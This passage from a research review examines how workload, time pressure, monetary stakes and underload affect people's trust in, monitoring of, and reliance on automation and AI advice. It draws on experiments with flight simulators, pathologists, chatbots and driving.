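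The standard for good monitoring is also open to argument. In the sampling model, the best way to monitor doesn't depend on how reliable the automation is. But in a simple comparison of the time and effort of a check with the expected loss from an error, checking becomes less worthwhile as reliability rises. Parasuraman and Manzey likewise accept that moving attention away from a highly reliable system may be rational. Whether a person was complacent can therefore depend on which kinds of effort and loss the researcher counts.

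Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argued more broadly that complacency is a folk concept, an everyday label that sounds like an explanation but has no clear mechanism behind it. An accident investigator might write that a pilot missed a warning because he was complacent, but no evidence could prove this wrong when the only sign of his complacency is that he missed the warning.

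The criticism works well against accident reports of that kind but less well against the experiments, in which researchers changed the automation's reliability or the number of tasks and measured what happened. The prediction that an aid would make people miss more conflicts could be tested, and it failed in Thackray and Touchstone's experiment. Attention also provides a mechanism that researchers can observe. The criticism still applies to the word "complacency", which suggests a character flaw even though most people behave this way in the right conditions.

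Some researchers think that people differ in how prone they are to complacency. Merritt and colleagues wrote ten questionnaire items about using and monitoring automation. They set many of the items in busy situations because they expected nearly everyone to claim to monitor well when they had no reason not to. Among 475 people surveyed online, those with more favourable attitudes to monitoring were less complacent in imagined scenarios (r = −0.42). Attitudes to using automation to reduce workload were not significantly related to complacency. People reported both their attitudes and their imagined behaviour, so the correlation may partly reflect a wish to be consistent.

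### Do busy people stop updating their view of the automation?

Other tasks may also affect monitoring by preventing people from learning how reliable the automation is. A busy operator who doesn't look at the gauges won't see the automation fail. If she still believes it is reliable, she has little reason to start looking.

A simple model of learning shows how this could happen. It is one of several that Strickland and colleagues compared in their study of how people judge an aid's reliability:

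new estimate = old estimate + a × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the automation was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *a* sets how much each experience changes the estimate. Suppose an operator's estimate is 0.90 and *a* is 0.1. If she sees a failure, her estimate falls to 0.81. If she overlooks the failure, she counts it as a success and her estimate rises to 0.91.

Over a long period, these small mistakes add up to an overestimate of the automation's reliability. If automation is 87.5% reliable, an operator who notices 97% of its failures, as people with one task did in 1993, would come to think it is about 88% reliable. An operator who notices only 33% and counts the rest as successes would think it is about 96% reliable, and so believe that it fails a third as often as it does.

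This depends on her counting the times she wasn't looking as successes. If she leaves those times out, her estimate of the automation's reliability will be right on average, but it will change more slowly because she has fewer observations. She would then misjudge the automation mainly when its reliability suddenly drops.

Little direct evidence supports the hypothesis. The students in the experiments that Strickland and colleagues re-analysed were slow to adjust their estimates, even though they learned after every ship whether the aid had been right. People who see only some of the aid's errors would probably adjust even more slowly, but the experiments did not vary how busy the students were.

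The 1993 experiment suggests that busy people don't stop learning altogether. People whose automation alternated between high and low reliability kept up their monitoring even with two manual tasks to do, so they must have noticed enough of the failures to stay wary. Foroughi and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. People caught about the same share of failures on the 70% display as on the 95% display, which could mean that they never learned the difference or that they knew it and scanned all the displays the same way.

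Asking people to estimate the automation's reliability during a busy period, or taking the other tasks away, would help separate these possibilities. If people neglect automation only because other tasks compete for their attention, their monitoring should recover as soon as those tasks stop. If they also overestimate the automation's reliability, they should keep neglecting it until they see it fail.

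The method in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection* (2026) could measure the delay. The paper analyses an experiment in which people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the help of automation that became less reliable without warning. It estimates how far reliability has to fall, within a given period of monitoring, before people have a 50% chance of reporting a failure. If busy people are slower to update, they should need a larger fall than people with no other task.

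## Does a heavier workload make people trust and use automation more?

Foroughi and colleagues, among others, found that busy people miss more of an automated system's failures. They don't necessarily trust the system more, though. In several flight-simulation experiments, people trusted an automated aid less when their other work became harder. But people under pressure seem more willing to accept automated help, even help they doubt. Most of these experiments were small, and one failed to make people feel busier.

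### Harder work, lower trust

Much of the evidence comes from the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a NASA flight simulation with the same kind of joystick tracking and gauge-watching as the 1993 complacency experiment. In *Automation trust and attention allocation in multitasking workspace*, Karpinsky, Chancey and colleagues (2018) gave people an automated gauge-warning system that was right only 70% of the time. When they made the tracking harder, people looked at the gauges less and reported less trust in the system, although it was as reliable as before.

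This combination is puzzling because people who trust automation less should check it more, but these people checked it less. Karpinsky and colleagues tested whether the drop in trust could statistically account for the drop in checking. It could in their first experiment, but not in their second.

Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019), in *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*, suggest that the influence may run the other way, with people absorbed in tracking seeing less of what the aid does, misjudging it and so trusting it less. But misjudging an aid could just as easily raise trust, because someone who overlooks its errors may count them as successes. Perhaps people who see little of what an aid does have little reason to rate it highly.

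### A penalty for doing badly

Sato and colleagues also suspected that people had neglected the aid because nothing bad happened to them when they performed poorly. They gave the same two tasks to 40 people and analysed the data from 38. The researchers told half of them that they would have to repeat the experiment if they did badly, but never carried out the threat. Everyone did one 20-minute session with easier tracking and one with harder tracking. In each session the aid gave 20 warnings, six of them false, and never missed a real fault.

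Halfway through each session, people answered questions about their trust in the aid. Five questions measured performance trust, which is trust based on what the automation does, on a scale from 5 to 60. Without the threat, people trusted the aid less during harder tracking (42.84) than during easier tracking (46.31). With the threat, they trusted it more during harder tracking (48.47) than during easier tracking (45.21).

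The researchers express the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors, which show how many times more likely the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't. The Bayes factor was 4.60 for the interaction, meaning that load affected trust differently in the two groups. Someone who had thought such a difference 50% likely should now think it about 82% likely (4.60 ÷ 5.60), which is well short of proof.

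The evidence for changes within each group is weaker. The fall in trust without the threat had a Bayes factor of 0.75, so the data slightly favour no change. The rise in trust with the threat had a Bayes factor of 1.88, which would move someone who thought a rise was 50% likely to thinking it was about 65% likely.

The harder tracking didn't make people feel much busier either. On the NASA-TLX, which Sato and colleagues scored from 6 to 126, workload averaged 51.7 in the harder sessions and 49.8 in the easier ones, and the Bayes factor favoured no difference by about 3 to 1. People did look back from the gauges to the target slightly more often during harder tracking, so the change had some effect. But because reported workload hardly changed, the experiment can't show much about how a heavy workload affects trust, and the paper's title overstates the evidence.

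The threat, by contrast, did make people see more risk. Those who heard it rated the risk at 44 out of 60 on average, compared with 30 for those who did not.

### Priorities and interruptions

In a follow-up experiment, Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022) added a third task, keeping fuel tanks at the right level (*Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*). Among the 34 students analysed, harder tracking now raised reported workload from 66 to 77. The researchers also set each student a tracking target. One group had to track better than in a practice session, while the other could track worse, leaving that group more attention for the gauges and the fuel.

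In their introduction, they write that load lowers performance trust only when people perceive high risk. This reverses the earlier result, since in the original scores trust fell only in the group that heard no threat.

| Experiment | Condition | Performance trust, harder tracking | Performance trust, easier tracking | Bayes factor for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues, 2019 | No threat | 42.84 | 46.31 | 0.75 |
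| Sato and colleagues, 2019 | Threat of repeating the experiment | 48.47 | 45.21 | 1.88 |
| Sato and colleagues, 2022 | Tracking could slip | 40.41 | 45.53 | 16.64 |
| Sato and colleagues, 2022 | Tracking came first | 42.82 | 42.82 | 0.25 |

The third row is the table's strongest evidence that a harder task lowers trust. The result in the fourth row surprised the researchers, who had expected trust to fall most among people who put tracking first. They suggest these people may have had too little attention left to form a proper view of the aid.

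Looking at an aid less does not seem to be enough to make people trust it less. Eye movements showed that students who put tracking first spent 10% of the time looking at the gauges, compared with 14% in the other group, but the researchers found no evidence that the first group trusted the aid less overall.

The questionnaire's wording may explain part of the fall in trust. All five performance-trust questions mention the person's own performance, as in "The automated aid's advice consistently helps me perform well." Someone struggling with the joystick might disagree with that even if she thinks the aid works as well as ever. The students also filled in the 12-item trust checklist, which covers whether the system is reliable and dependable without mentioning their own performance. There, the researchers found no substantial evidence that load changed trust. But wording can't be the whole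 explanation, because students who put tracking first also tracked much worse in the harder session, and their performance trust didn't fall.

Interruptions can also keep people busy. In *Number of interrupting events influences response time in multitasking* (Sato, Jackson and Yamani, 2024), people responded to spoken messages while they tracked the target and watched the gauges with a 70% reliable aid. Trust was again lower when tracking was harder, but the number of messages did not affect it. This fits Horrey and Wickens's view of how tasks interfere, because people have to look away from the gauges to track a drifting target but mostly don't have to for a spoken message.

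### Help with the part that got harder

*Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that people trusted a robot more under high load. In the experiment, 54 people worked with a robot arm to stack ten blocks into a pyramid, at three levels of difficulty. Before each of the robot's moves, the person could either let it go ahead or take control, which meant giving up the reward for that block. If the pyramid collapsed, the person lost all the money earned in that task.

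They also earned substantially more under high load, so they may have trusted the robot more because the work was going well. Money was at stake throughout, so the experiment is more like the flight simulation with a threat than the one without.

The type of help may matter too. In the flight simulations, the tracking got harder but the aid helped only with the gauges, whereas the robot could do the task that had become hard. If people compare their trust in automation with their confidence in themselves, as Lee and Moray proposed, a person who starts to doubt her own stacking has a reason to prefer the robot's. This is a guess until someone varies the load and the type of help in the same experiment.

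### Do busier people hand over more work?

Ranes and colleagues at a US Army laboratory tested automation use directly in an experiment published in November 2025. In a version of the same flight simulation, 17 aviators did four tasks at once: tracking, watching gauges, managing fuel and handling communications. They could switch on automation for any task at any time. If their performance on a task fell below a threshold, the screen displayed an offer to automate it.

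In this study, "reliance" means how long the automation was on, and "compliance" means agreeing to hand over a task after a prompt, which is a bigger step than responding to a warning light.

Aviators rated their workload higher when they accepted prompts (an average of 20.78) than when they ignored them (15.85). The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001) and remained so in a check designed for data in which one outcome is rare (p = 0.036).

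The difference doesn't prove that workload made them accept help, because the researchers didn't control how busy an aviator was when a prompt appeared. Prompts came only after performance had slipped, and a bad slip could make an aviator feel busier and also give him a better reason to accept. Dealing with the prompt might also have added to the workload he reported.

The experiment mainly varied the order of difficulty levels. In some trials the levels went 3, 9, 6, 9, 3, and in others they went 9, 3, 9, 6, 9. If the stretches were equally long, the average levels were 6.0 and 7.2. Aviators used automation about equally in both sequences, but the difference in average difficulty was too small to show much about the effect of load.

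The type of task made a clearer difference. Aviators switched on automation unprompted for fuel management in 59 of 68 trials and for tracking in 51, but for communications in only 25 and for watching gauges in 24. Ranes and colleagues point out that fuel management and tracking need continuous attention, which makes them natural tasks to hand over.

Using automation improved aviators' performance but hardly changed the workload they reported. Task scores were about one point higher for each additional 10% of the time that automation was on. The researchers infer that aviators still had plenty to do because they kept monitoring the automation.

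Another explanation is that aviators switched the automation on when they were busiest. Suppose automation cuts workload from 30 to 20 during the hardest moments, and workload is also 20 during easier stretches without it. Average workload would then be 20 whether the automation was on or off, hiding the benefit. To rule this out, researchers would have to control when the automation was on.

The seventeen participants were a small and unusual sample. All but one were men, and they averaged 39 years of age and about 2,200 flight hours. The students in the experiments by Sato's group were mostly in their early twenties and had no experience with the simulation. Because automation is spreading to cars and homes, where users vary much more, McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2011), in *Understanding the Effect of Workload on Automation Use*, studied both younger and older adults.

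### When extra use stops helping

Whether busy people should hand over more work depends on how reliable the automation is. Wickens and Dixon (2007) synthesized earlier research in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* and estimated that people do better without an aid once its reliability falls below about 70%. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold at about 75% and notes that people may keep depending on an aid that falls below it.

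Poor reliability does most harm when workload is high, and a simple sum shows why. Suppose a person goes along with the aid in a share *d* of cases and judges the rest herself:

accuracy = d × r + (1 − d) × m

Here *r* is the aid's reliability and *m* is her accuracy when she judges for herself. In this invented example, *m* is 75%, and she follows the aid in 20% of cases when she has time to spare and in 80% when she is busy.

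| Reliability of the aid | Accuracy with time to spare | Accuracy when busy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 87% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 60% | 72% | 63% |

When she has time to spare, she does most of the judging herself, so the aid's quality has little effect on her accuracy. When she is busy, her accuracy depends mostly on the aid's, and the 60% reliable aid lowers her accuracy by 12 percentage points instead of 3.

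The break-even point in this example is the person's own accuracy, so it is unlikely to be the same for everyone. A busy person probably judges less accurately alone, so a less accurate aid might still be worth following. The calculation also leaves out the attention that the aid frees for other tasks. An estimate of 70% or 75% is best read as a rough average over many tasks and people.

The trust experiments by Karpinsky's and Sato's groups all used aids that were 70% reliable. An aid like that may barely help, so people who trust it less when their workload is heavier are not necessarily making a mistake. The results may not carry over to an autopilot that is right nearly all the time.

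The aviators switched on automation that was 70% reliable about as much as automation that was 90% reliable. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both seemed good enough to aviators with four tasks to do. If both really were good enough, the aviators lost little by treating them alike. But if the less reliable system was near the break-even point, they used it as much as a much better one.

### Using automation without trusting it

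Neither the aviators' general tendency to trust automation nor their trust after each trial predicted how long they kept it on. But in a group of 17, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest link of the kind that reviews of trust and reliance report.

Other experiments with the simulation also found that people's trust in automation does not always match their behaviour. In *Effects Of Automation Reliability And Trust On System Monitoring Performance* (2018), people monitored worse when the automation was 90% reliable than when it was 50% reliable, but their trust in it seemed to make little difference. In the 2019 experiment by Sato and colleagues, people under threat gave the aid higher trust ratings during harder tracking, but the researchers found no clear evidence that the threat changed where they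 looked or how well they performed.

Workload may be one reason for the gap between trust and use. *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (Daly, 2002), a US Air Force thesis, tested this in a simulated command centre. The study was motivated by concern about information warfare, in which an enemy tampers with the data commanders see. Daly varied how trustworthy the automation was and how much work people had. People who trusted the automation more used it more, but a high task load appeared to weaken that link.

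A weaker link between trust and use could mean that people who trust the automation stop using it, or that people who distrust it use it anyway. The second seems more likely. Guo and colleagues, citing a 2004 paper by Biros and co-authors, report that people under high load relied more on automated help whether or not they believed its suggestions. That paper apparently covers the same experiment as Daly's thesis, which Biros supervised.

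One possible explanation is the effort that checking takes. Daly describes earlier research by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people used automation more as unreliable information became harder to verify, regardless of how unreliable it was. An officer who suspects that an enemy has altered the positions on his screen can check them by other means if he has time. If ten more decisions are waiting, he may act on those positions even though he still distrusts them.

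## What do time pressure and high stakes do to the use of AI advice?

A doctor in an emergency room may have two minutes to act on an AI program's diagnosis, and the patient may die if the diagnosis is wrong. The high stakes give the doctor more reason to check it, but checking uses scarce time and may not be possible before the deadline.

Deadlines led people to follow more wrong advice in some experiments and made no difference in others. Paying people to be right made them follow less wrong advice in some experiments, but they still followed a lot of it.

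### Pathologists with ten seconds to decide

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Hospitals need such estimates because some molecular tests are reliable only if a sample contains enough tumour DNA.

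Each person judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged them again with an AI program's estimate on the screen. Both times, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The estimates came from a real program, which was highly accurate on about half of the images but made many errors on some of the others.

The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. They counted automation bias only when a person was right alone but then gave a wrong second estimate after the AI gave a wrong one. This happened in 38 of the 560 estimates that people made with the AI, or about 7%. The rate was the same with and without the countdown, at 19 cases in 280 estimates each.

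The 560 estimates include those for which the AI was right, so people who had the right answer and then saw wrong advice must have given in to it more than 7% of the time. But some people might have changed their answers after two weeks even without the AI.

The countdown did seem to make the errors larger. In the 38 cases of automation bias, estimates were off by an average of 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 points with it. Rosbach and colleagues describe this difference but did not test it statistically. The 8.4-point gap could easily be chance, because the errors varied widely and each group had only 19 cases (the standard error of the gap is about 6 points).

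Across all the images, people's estimates also moved further towards the AI's when they were hurried. The researchers measured this by dividing the change in a person's estimate by that change plus the remaining distance to the AI's estimate. A person who starts at 20%, sees advice of 40% and settles on 30% scores 0.5. The average score was significantly higher with the countdown (0.55) than without it (0.49). However, the formula counts any change, even one away from the advice. If hurried estimates are more erratic, the score could rise without people relying on the AI more.

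### How the number and size of errors can come apart

Suppose a pathologist correctly estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells. She moves her estimate a quarter of the way towards the AI's when she has time to think, and three-quarters of the way when she is hurried.

| AI's estimate | Her final estimate with time to think | Her final estimate when hurried |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% (wrong side of 25%, off by 10 points) | 50% (wrong side, off by 30 points) |
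| 32% | 23% (right side, off by 3 points) | 29% (wrong side, off by 9 points) |

In the first row, hurrying triples the error but doesn't change her decision, because she ends up above the 25% threshold either way. In the second row, hurrying turns a right decision into a wrong one, although the error is still fairly small. The same increase in reliance can therefore produce larger errors or more wrong decisions, depending on how wrong the advice is and where the threshold lies.

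A larger error isn't always more harmful. If a test needs at least 25% tumour cells, the laboratory will wrongly go ahead with it whether she reports 30% or 50%. If the test needs at least 40%, only the 50% estimate would mislead the laboratory.

In the experiment, the AI reduced people's average error from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But when people switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold, they went from right to wrong 38 times and from wrong to right only 29 times.

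### Should advice come before or after a first answer?

If people have little time, it may matter when they see the advice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) studied this with a logic puzzle in which online participants chose medicines for sick aliens. Some saw the AI's recommendation and a short explanation along with the puzzle, while others saw them only after giving a first answer. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

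The time pressure was mild. One timer counted down the session and another gave a "recommended" 60 seconds per puzzle, but participants could go over the time. The researchers defined overreliance as giving the same answer as the AI when its recommendation was wrong or second-best.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed five-minute blocks. Among those who saw the advice first, overreliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, but the difference was not significant. People who had worked under time pressure kept working quickly after the timers disappeared, so the untimed blocks were a poor comparison. This also suggests that habits formed under time pressure can last after the pressure ends.

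The second experiment avoided the problem by giving each of 316 people either timers throughout or none. With timers, overreliance on advice shown first rose from 41% to 59%, a significant increase. When the advice came after a first answer, overreliance rose from 36% to 44%, which Swaroop and colleagues call marginal.

Showing the AI's advice first was still a good choice for people in a hurry. The average times and scores give a rough estimate of how many points each person would earn in a 20-minute session with timers. The best medicine scores 1 point and the second-best half a point.

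| Type of help | Seconds per puzzle | Average score per puzzle | Puzzles in 20 minutes | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first | 41 | 0.74 | 29 | 22 |
| Advice after a first answer | 55 | 0.76 | 22 | 17 |
| No AI | 44 | 0.51 | 27 | 14 |

People who saw the advice first relied on it too much, but they lost little accuracy because the advice was usually good and half of the flawed recommendations still earned them half a point each. Slower work would be better if a wrong answer did far more harm than a delay, or if there were only a few patients to treat.

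The best time to show advice may also depend on the person. Some people saw advice at different moments on different puzzles, and Swaroop and colleagues looked separately at those who tended to overrely. On hard puzzles under time pressure, this group scored 70% when they saw the advice after giving a first answer and 55% when they saw it before answering. People who overrelied less did about equally well either way. The researchers made this comparison after the fact, so another experiment would need to confirm it.

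### When people have to ask the AI for help

People often have to ask a chatbot for advice, which takes time. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning problems with a tempting wrong answer and let them consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to about half the problems and the tempting wrong one to the rest.

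In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, with 359 people, those without a chatbot solved 46% of the problems. Those with one solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. People who consulted it followed its wrong answers 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting the AI's answer with little scrutiny.

The 80% figure exaggerates the harm, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. People without the chatbot got more than half of the problems wrong. Access to a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. This is a better measure of the harm, although it includes people who never consulted the chatbot.

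In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 228 people had 30 seconds per problem and 257 had unlimited time. The time limit didn't make people consult the chatbot more (50% of problems with the limit, 54% without) or follow its wrong answers more (72% with, 75% without). People followed right answers less often under the limit (67% with, 80% without), but the researchers found no reliable evidence that the limit changed how well people told right advice from wrong.

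When they pooled all their experiments, they concluded that time pressure increased cognitive surrender, with an odds ratio of 3.19. This seems to contradict the second experiment, but in the pooled data the share of people who followed wrong advice rose by only about 4 points under time pressure. The share who rejected it and got the right answer fell by about 12 points, to 6%, while the share who rejected it but still got the problem wrong rose by about 8 points, to 14%.

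The odds ratio appears to compare only the first two groups, since their shares give a similar figure. If so, the time limit mainly stopped people from solving the problem after they had rejected the chatbot's answer. The odds ratio is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88.

### Why do the effects of deadlines differ?

Haduong and Smith (2024) found in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* that a deadline can make people worse at handling both correct and incorrect advice. They asked 302 online workers whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people do little better than chance. Each worker gave an answer, saw the AI's, and could then switch. The AI was wrong on half of the 24 reviews. In the timed condition, workers earned a bonus for a correct answer only if they gave it within 30 seconds.

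Some workers saw no explanation for the AI's answer, some saw highlighted words that had influenced it, and some saw an explanation written by ChatGPT. The effects were clearest with ChatGPT's explanations. Under the time limit, workers in this group were more likely to give up a right initial answer for wrong advice, and less likely to accept right advice when their initial answer was wrong. Both changes were statistically significant before correction for multiple tests.

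Haduong and Smith's results fit better with hurried workers becoming worse at telling good AI advice from bad than with workers relying on the AI more. Haduong and Smith say that these workers relied heavily on the AI, and one did report simply going along with it, but if everyone had relied on it more, they would also have accepted more of its right advice. The workers used an average of only 20 of the 30 seconds they had for each review.

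These measures are noisy for each worker, who saw only four reviews with wrong advice in each condition and would have started with the right answer on about two of them.

| Experiment | Time limit | How often the advice was flawed | Effect of the limit on following wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | 10-second countdown | Many errors on some images | No change in how often it overturned right answers |
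| Swaroop and colleagues, first experiment, advice first | 60 seconds recommended | 40%, half of it second-best | 51% to 56%, not significant |
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment, advice first | 60 seconds recommended | 40%, half of it second-best | 41% to 59%, significant |
| Shaw and Nave | 30 seconds | About 50% | 75% to 72% when people consulted the chatbot |
| Haduong and Smith, ChatGPT explanations | 30 seconds to earn a bonus | 50% | People with the right answer gave it up more often |

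The strictness of the time limit doesn't explain the pattern, since the mildest limit produced one of the clearest increases. The steps people had to take to use the advice may matter more. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, the recommendation was already on the screen, so copying it was the quickest way to finish, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants had to consult the chatbot and read its reply before time ran out.

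The effect of a deadline may also depend on which part of the decision it shortens. Swaroop and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Cao and co-authors in which people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Less time for the first answer didn't consistently increase reliance, while less time to reconsider usually reduced it. If people have no time to think about the advice, it's easiest to keep the answer they already have.

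According to Rosbach and colleagues, a 2008 experiment by Rice and co-authors found that people relied on automation more under time pressure, while Rieger and Manzey (2022) found that they relied on it less. A similar explanation could apply to these older studies of decision aids, if a deadline pushes people towards whichever answer is quickest to give, whether that is the AI's or their own.

### Does paying people to be right help?

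In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, 238 people received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for every correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they had been right. Another 212 people received neither bonuses nor feedback. The bonuses and feedback made people who consulted the chatbot more selective, rather than more suspicious of it in general. They rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% among those without bonuses and feedback, and accepted 92% of its right answers, compared with 88%.

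It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the bonuses, because participants also received feedback. Feedback reveals that the chatbot makes mistakes, which could lead people to consider it less reliable even when nothing is at stake. To separate the two effects, researchers would need one group with only bonuses and another with only feedback. Even with both, people still followed 58% of the wrong answers they received.

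In Haduong and Smith's experiment, workers earned 50 cents for each correct answer, and in one condition they also lost 80 cents for each wrong one. The threatened loss made them spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. They also resisted wrong advice less than in the condition with only a bonus, by about 6% without an explanation and about 8% with ChatGPT's explanations.

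The difference between the two tasks may explain the difference in results. People can solve a reasoning problem if they think harder. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, everyone had to do one problem without the chatbot, and accuracy on it was 42% in the ordinary group and 64% in the group with bonuses and feedback. People judge only 55% of hotel reviews correctly, and extra effort may not help much. The AI judged 50% of them correctly, so a worker who always ignored it would have gained only 5 percentage points over one who always followed it. Since a right answer was worth $1.30 more than a wrong one, that gain comes to about 6.5 cents per review.

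ChatGPT's explanations could also have misled workers who took more care. Haduong and Smith had asked it to explain why a review was genuine or fake, and it could produce an explanation for either answer. Workers who spent longer reading would have found a plausible argument even when the advice was wrong.

### When people can decline to answer

In many real decisions, people can say they don't know the answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether higher stakes make people say so more often. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. Newer models were often right on most of the questions, so the experiments show how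 people respond to wrong advice, not how often current AI systems give it.

Three of the experiments compared people who had no money at stake with people who earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The third study had 843 participants, and those with money at stake saw a reminder of the payments with every question.

| Third study | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI available, no stakes | AI available, stakes |
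|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |

Stakes made people decline more often whether or not they could ask the AI, but access to the AI had a much larger effect on how often they declined. Stakes also reduced the average number of requests for advice from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six. In the second study, which explained the payments only at the start, stakes reduced requests but did not significantly change how often people declined.

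If the percentages in the table are shares of all six questions, people with money at stake and no AI got 27% right and 32% wrong, and lost an average of about 3 cents over the six. Those who could ask the AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost about 36 cents.

They may still have considered the stakes. With these payments, answering is worthwhile for anyone who thinks she is more than 50% likely to be right. In the second study, people who could ask the AI and had money at stake rated their confidence at 74 out of 100, compared with 38 for those without the AI. Someone that confident should answer. Her mistake is believing that the AI is probably right, and a larger payment alone would not correct that belief.

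Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain the results, because the advice was almost always wrong. But participants received no feedback showing this, and if they had found AI systems reliable before, following the advice may have seemed reasonable to them. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether people would decline as rarely if the advice were usually right.

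In the fourth study, the advice appeared automatically, so stakes couldn't reduce how often people saw it. Correct answers still rose from 7% to 14% with stakes, so some people rejected advice they were shown. They may have looked up the answers elsewhere, which the researchers didn't record. But stakes made no difference to accuracy among people without the AI, who had the same reason to look things up.

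### Risk and the choice between a person and a machine

Paying participants a few cents for a right answer is a weak substitute for danger. Researchers have also used imaginary military missions in which a wrong decision could kill people, although the participants are safe.

Pearson, Welk and colleagues, in *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids* (2016), had 126 students choose a route for a convoy through a hostile city. The automated advice was a computer map showing the sites of earlier bomb attacks and enemy territory, which pointed to one route. In a video, an intelligence officer recommended a different route, so the students could follow only one of the two.

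Students who saw the mission as riskier trusted the officer more, but perceived risk made no difference to their trust in the map and no significant difference to which route they chose. Pearson and colleagues don't report whether either route was safer, so the experiment can't show whether risk made people more likely to follow wrong advice.

An earlier experiment with the same kind of task, by Lyons and Stokes (2012), had the opposite result. According to Pearson and colleagues, the 40 participants relied more on the automated tool when the researchers made the mission riskier. Pearson and colleagues suspect that the human adviser's recommendations were inconsistent from one trial to the next, which might have led people to rely more on the tool.

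The two experiments also handled risk differently. Lyons and Stokes set the level of risk and recorded what people did. Pearson and colleagues waited until the students had chosen a route and rated their trust, then asked how risky the mission had seemed. A student who found the officer convincing might have judged the city more dangerous as a result, so trust may have raised perceived risk rather than the reverse.

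Both results are possible if higher stakes push people towards the adviser they already think is better. Pearson and colleagues mention a 2002 mid-air collision in which both crews faced the same danger and had almost no time. Automated systems told one crew to descend and the other to climb. The first crew followed its system, but the second followed an air traffic controller, who told them to descend as well.

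## What happens when automation leaves people too little to do?

The pilots in that collision had too much to decide and almost no time. People who supervise automation usually have the opposite problem, because for long stretches nothing goes wrong and they have nothing to do. They often don't monitor at their best during these stretches, which suggests that being busy isn't the only reason people neglect automation. Researchers disagree about the other reasons.

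### Why attention slips when little is happening

The longer people watch for rare, unpredictable signals, the worse they get at spotting them. This vigilance decline may be why some students in Thackray and Touchstone's radar experiment missed the conflict near the end of the session. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) cites an analysis of incident reports to NASA, which found a probable failure of vigilance in 77% of incidents with suspected overreliance on automation. But "vigilance failure", like "complacency", can be little more than a name for a missed problem.

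One explanation for the decline is that monitoring is hard work. Gouraud and colleagues cite several studies in which people found it stressful and mentally demanding, so a low task load can still produce a high workload. A second explanation is mind wandering, in which people's thoughts drift away from the task. A third is drowsiness, since a monotonous task does little to keep a tired person awake.

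Young and Stanton suggested that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when demand is low. Most theories treat that capacity as fixed, so taking work away leaves more to spare. Suppose a driver has 100 units of attention and automation cuts what she needs from 70 to 30. With a fixed capacity, she has 70 units left for an emergency. If her capacity has shrunk to 40, she has only 10 left, and a sudden hazard that needs 50 will overwhelm her until her capacity recovers.

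The four accounts make different predictions:

| Account | When monitoring should get worse | What should restore it | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching is tiring | Gradually | A rest | An earlier decline when the monitoring is harder |
| Mind wandering | In episodes | A more absorbing task | More misses when people report unrelated thoughts |
| Drowsiness | Gradually, and sooner after poor sleep | Sleep | Long eye closures before misses |
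| Shrinking capacity | Soon after demand falls | A busier task, after a delay | Alert people coping worse with a sudden problem if they had little to do beforehand |

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) includes two experiments that come close to testing Young and Stanton's idea. In both, drivers heard a series of identical sounds with an occasional odd one, while electrodes recorded the brain's response. Researchers usually take a larger response to the odd sound as a sign of more spare attention.

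In a simulator experiment by Solís-Marcos and co-authors (2017), 20 people rated manual driving as more mentally demanding than partial automation, yet their brains responded more strongly to odd sounds when they drove manually. Figalová and co-authors (2024) also found a stronger response during manual driving in a study of 30 drivers on real roads, who rated the workload of the two modes about the same.

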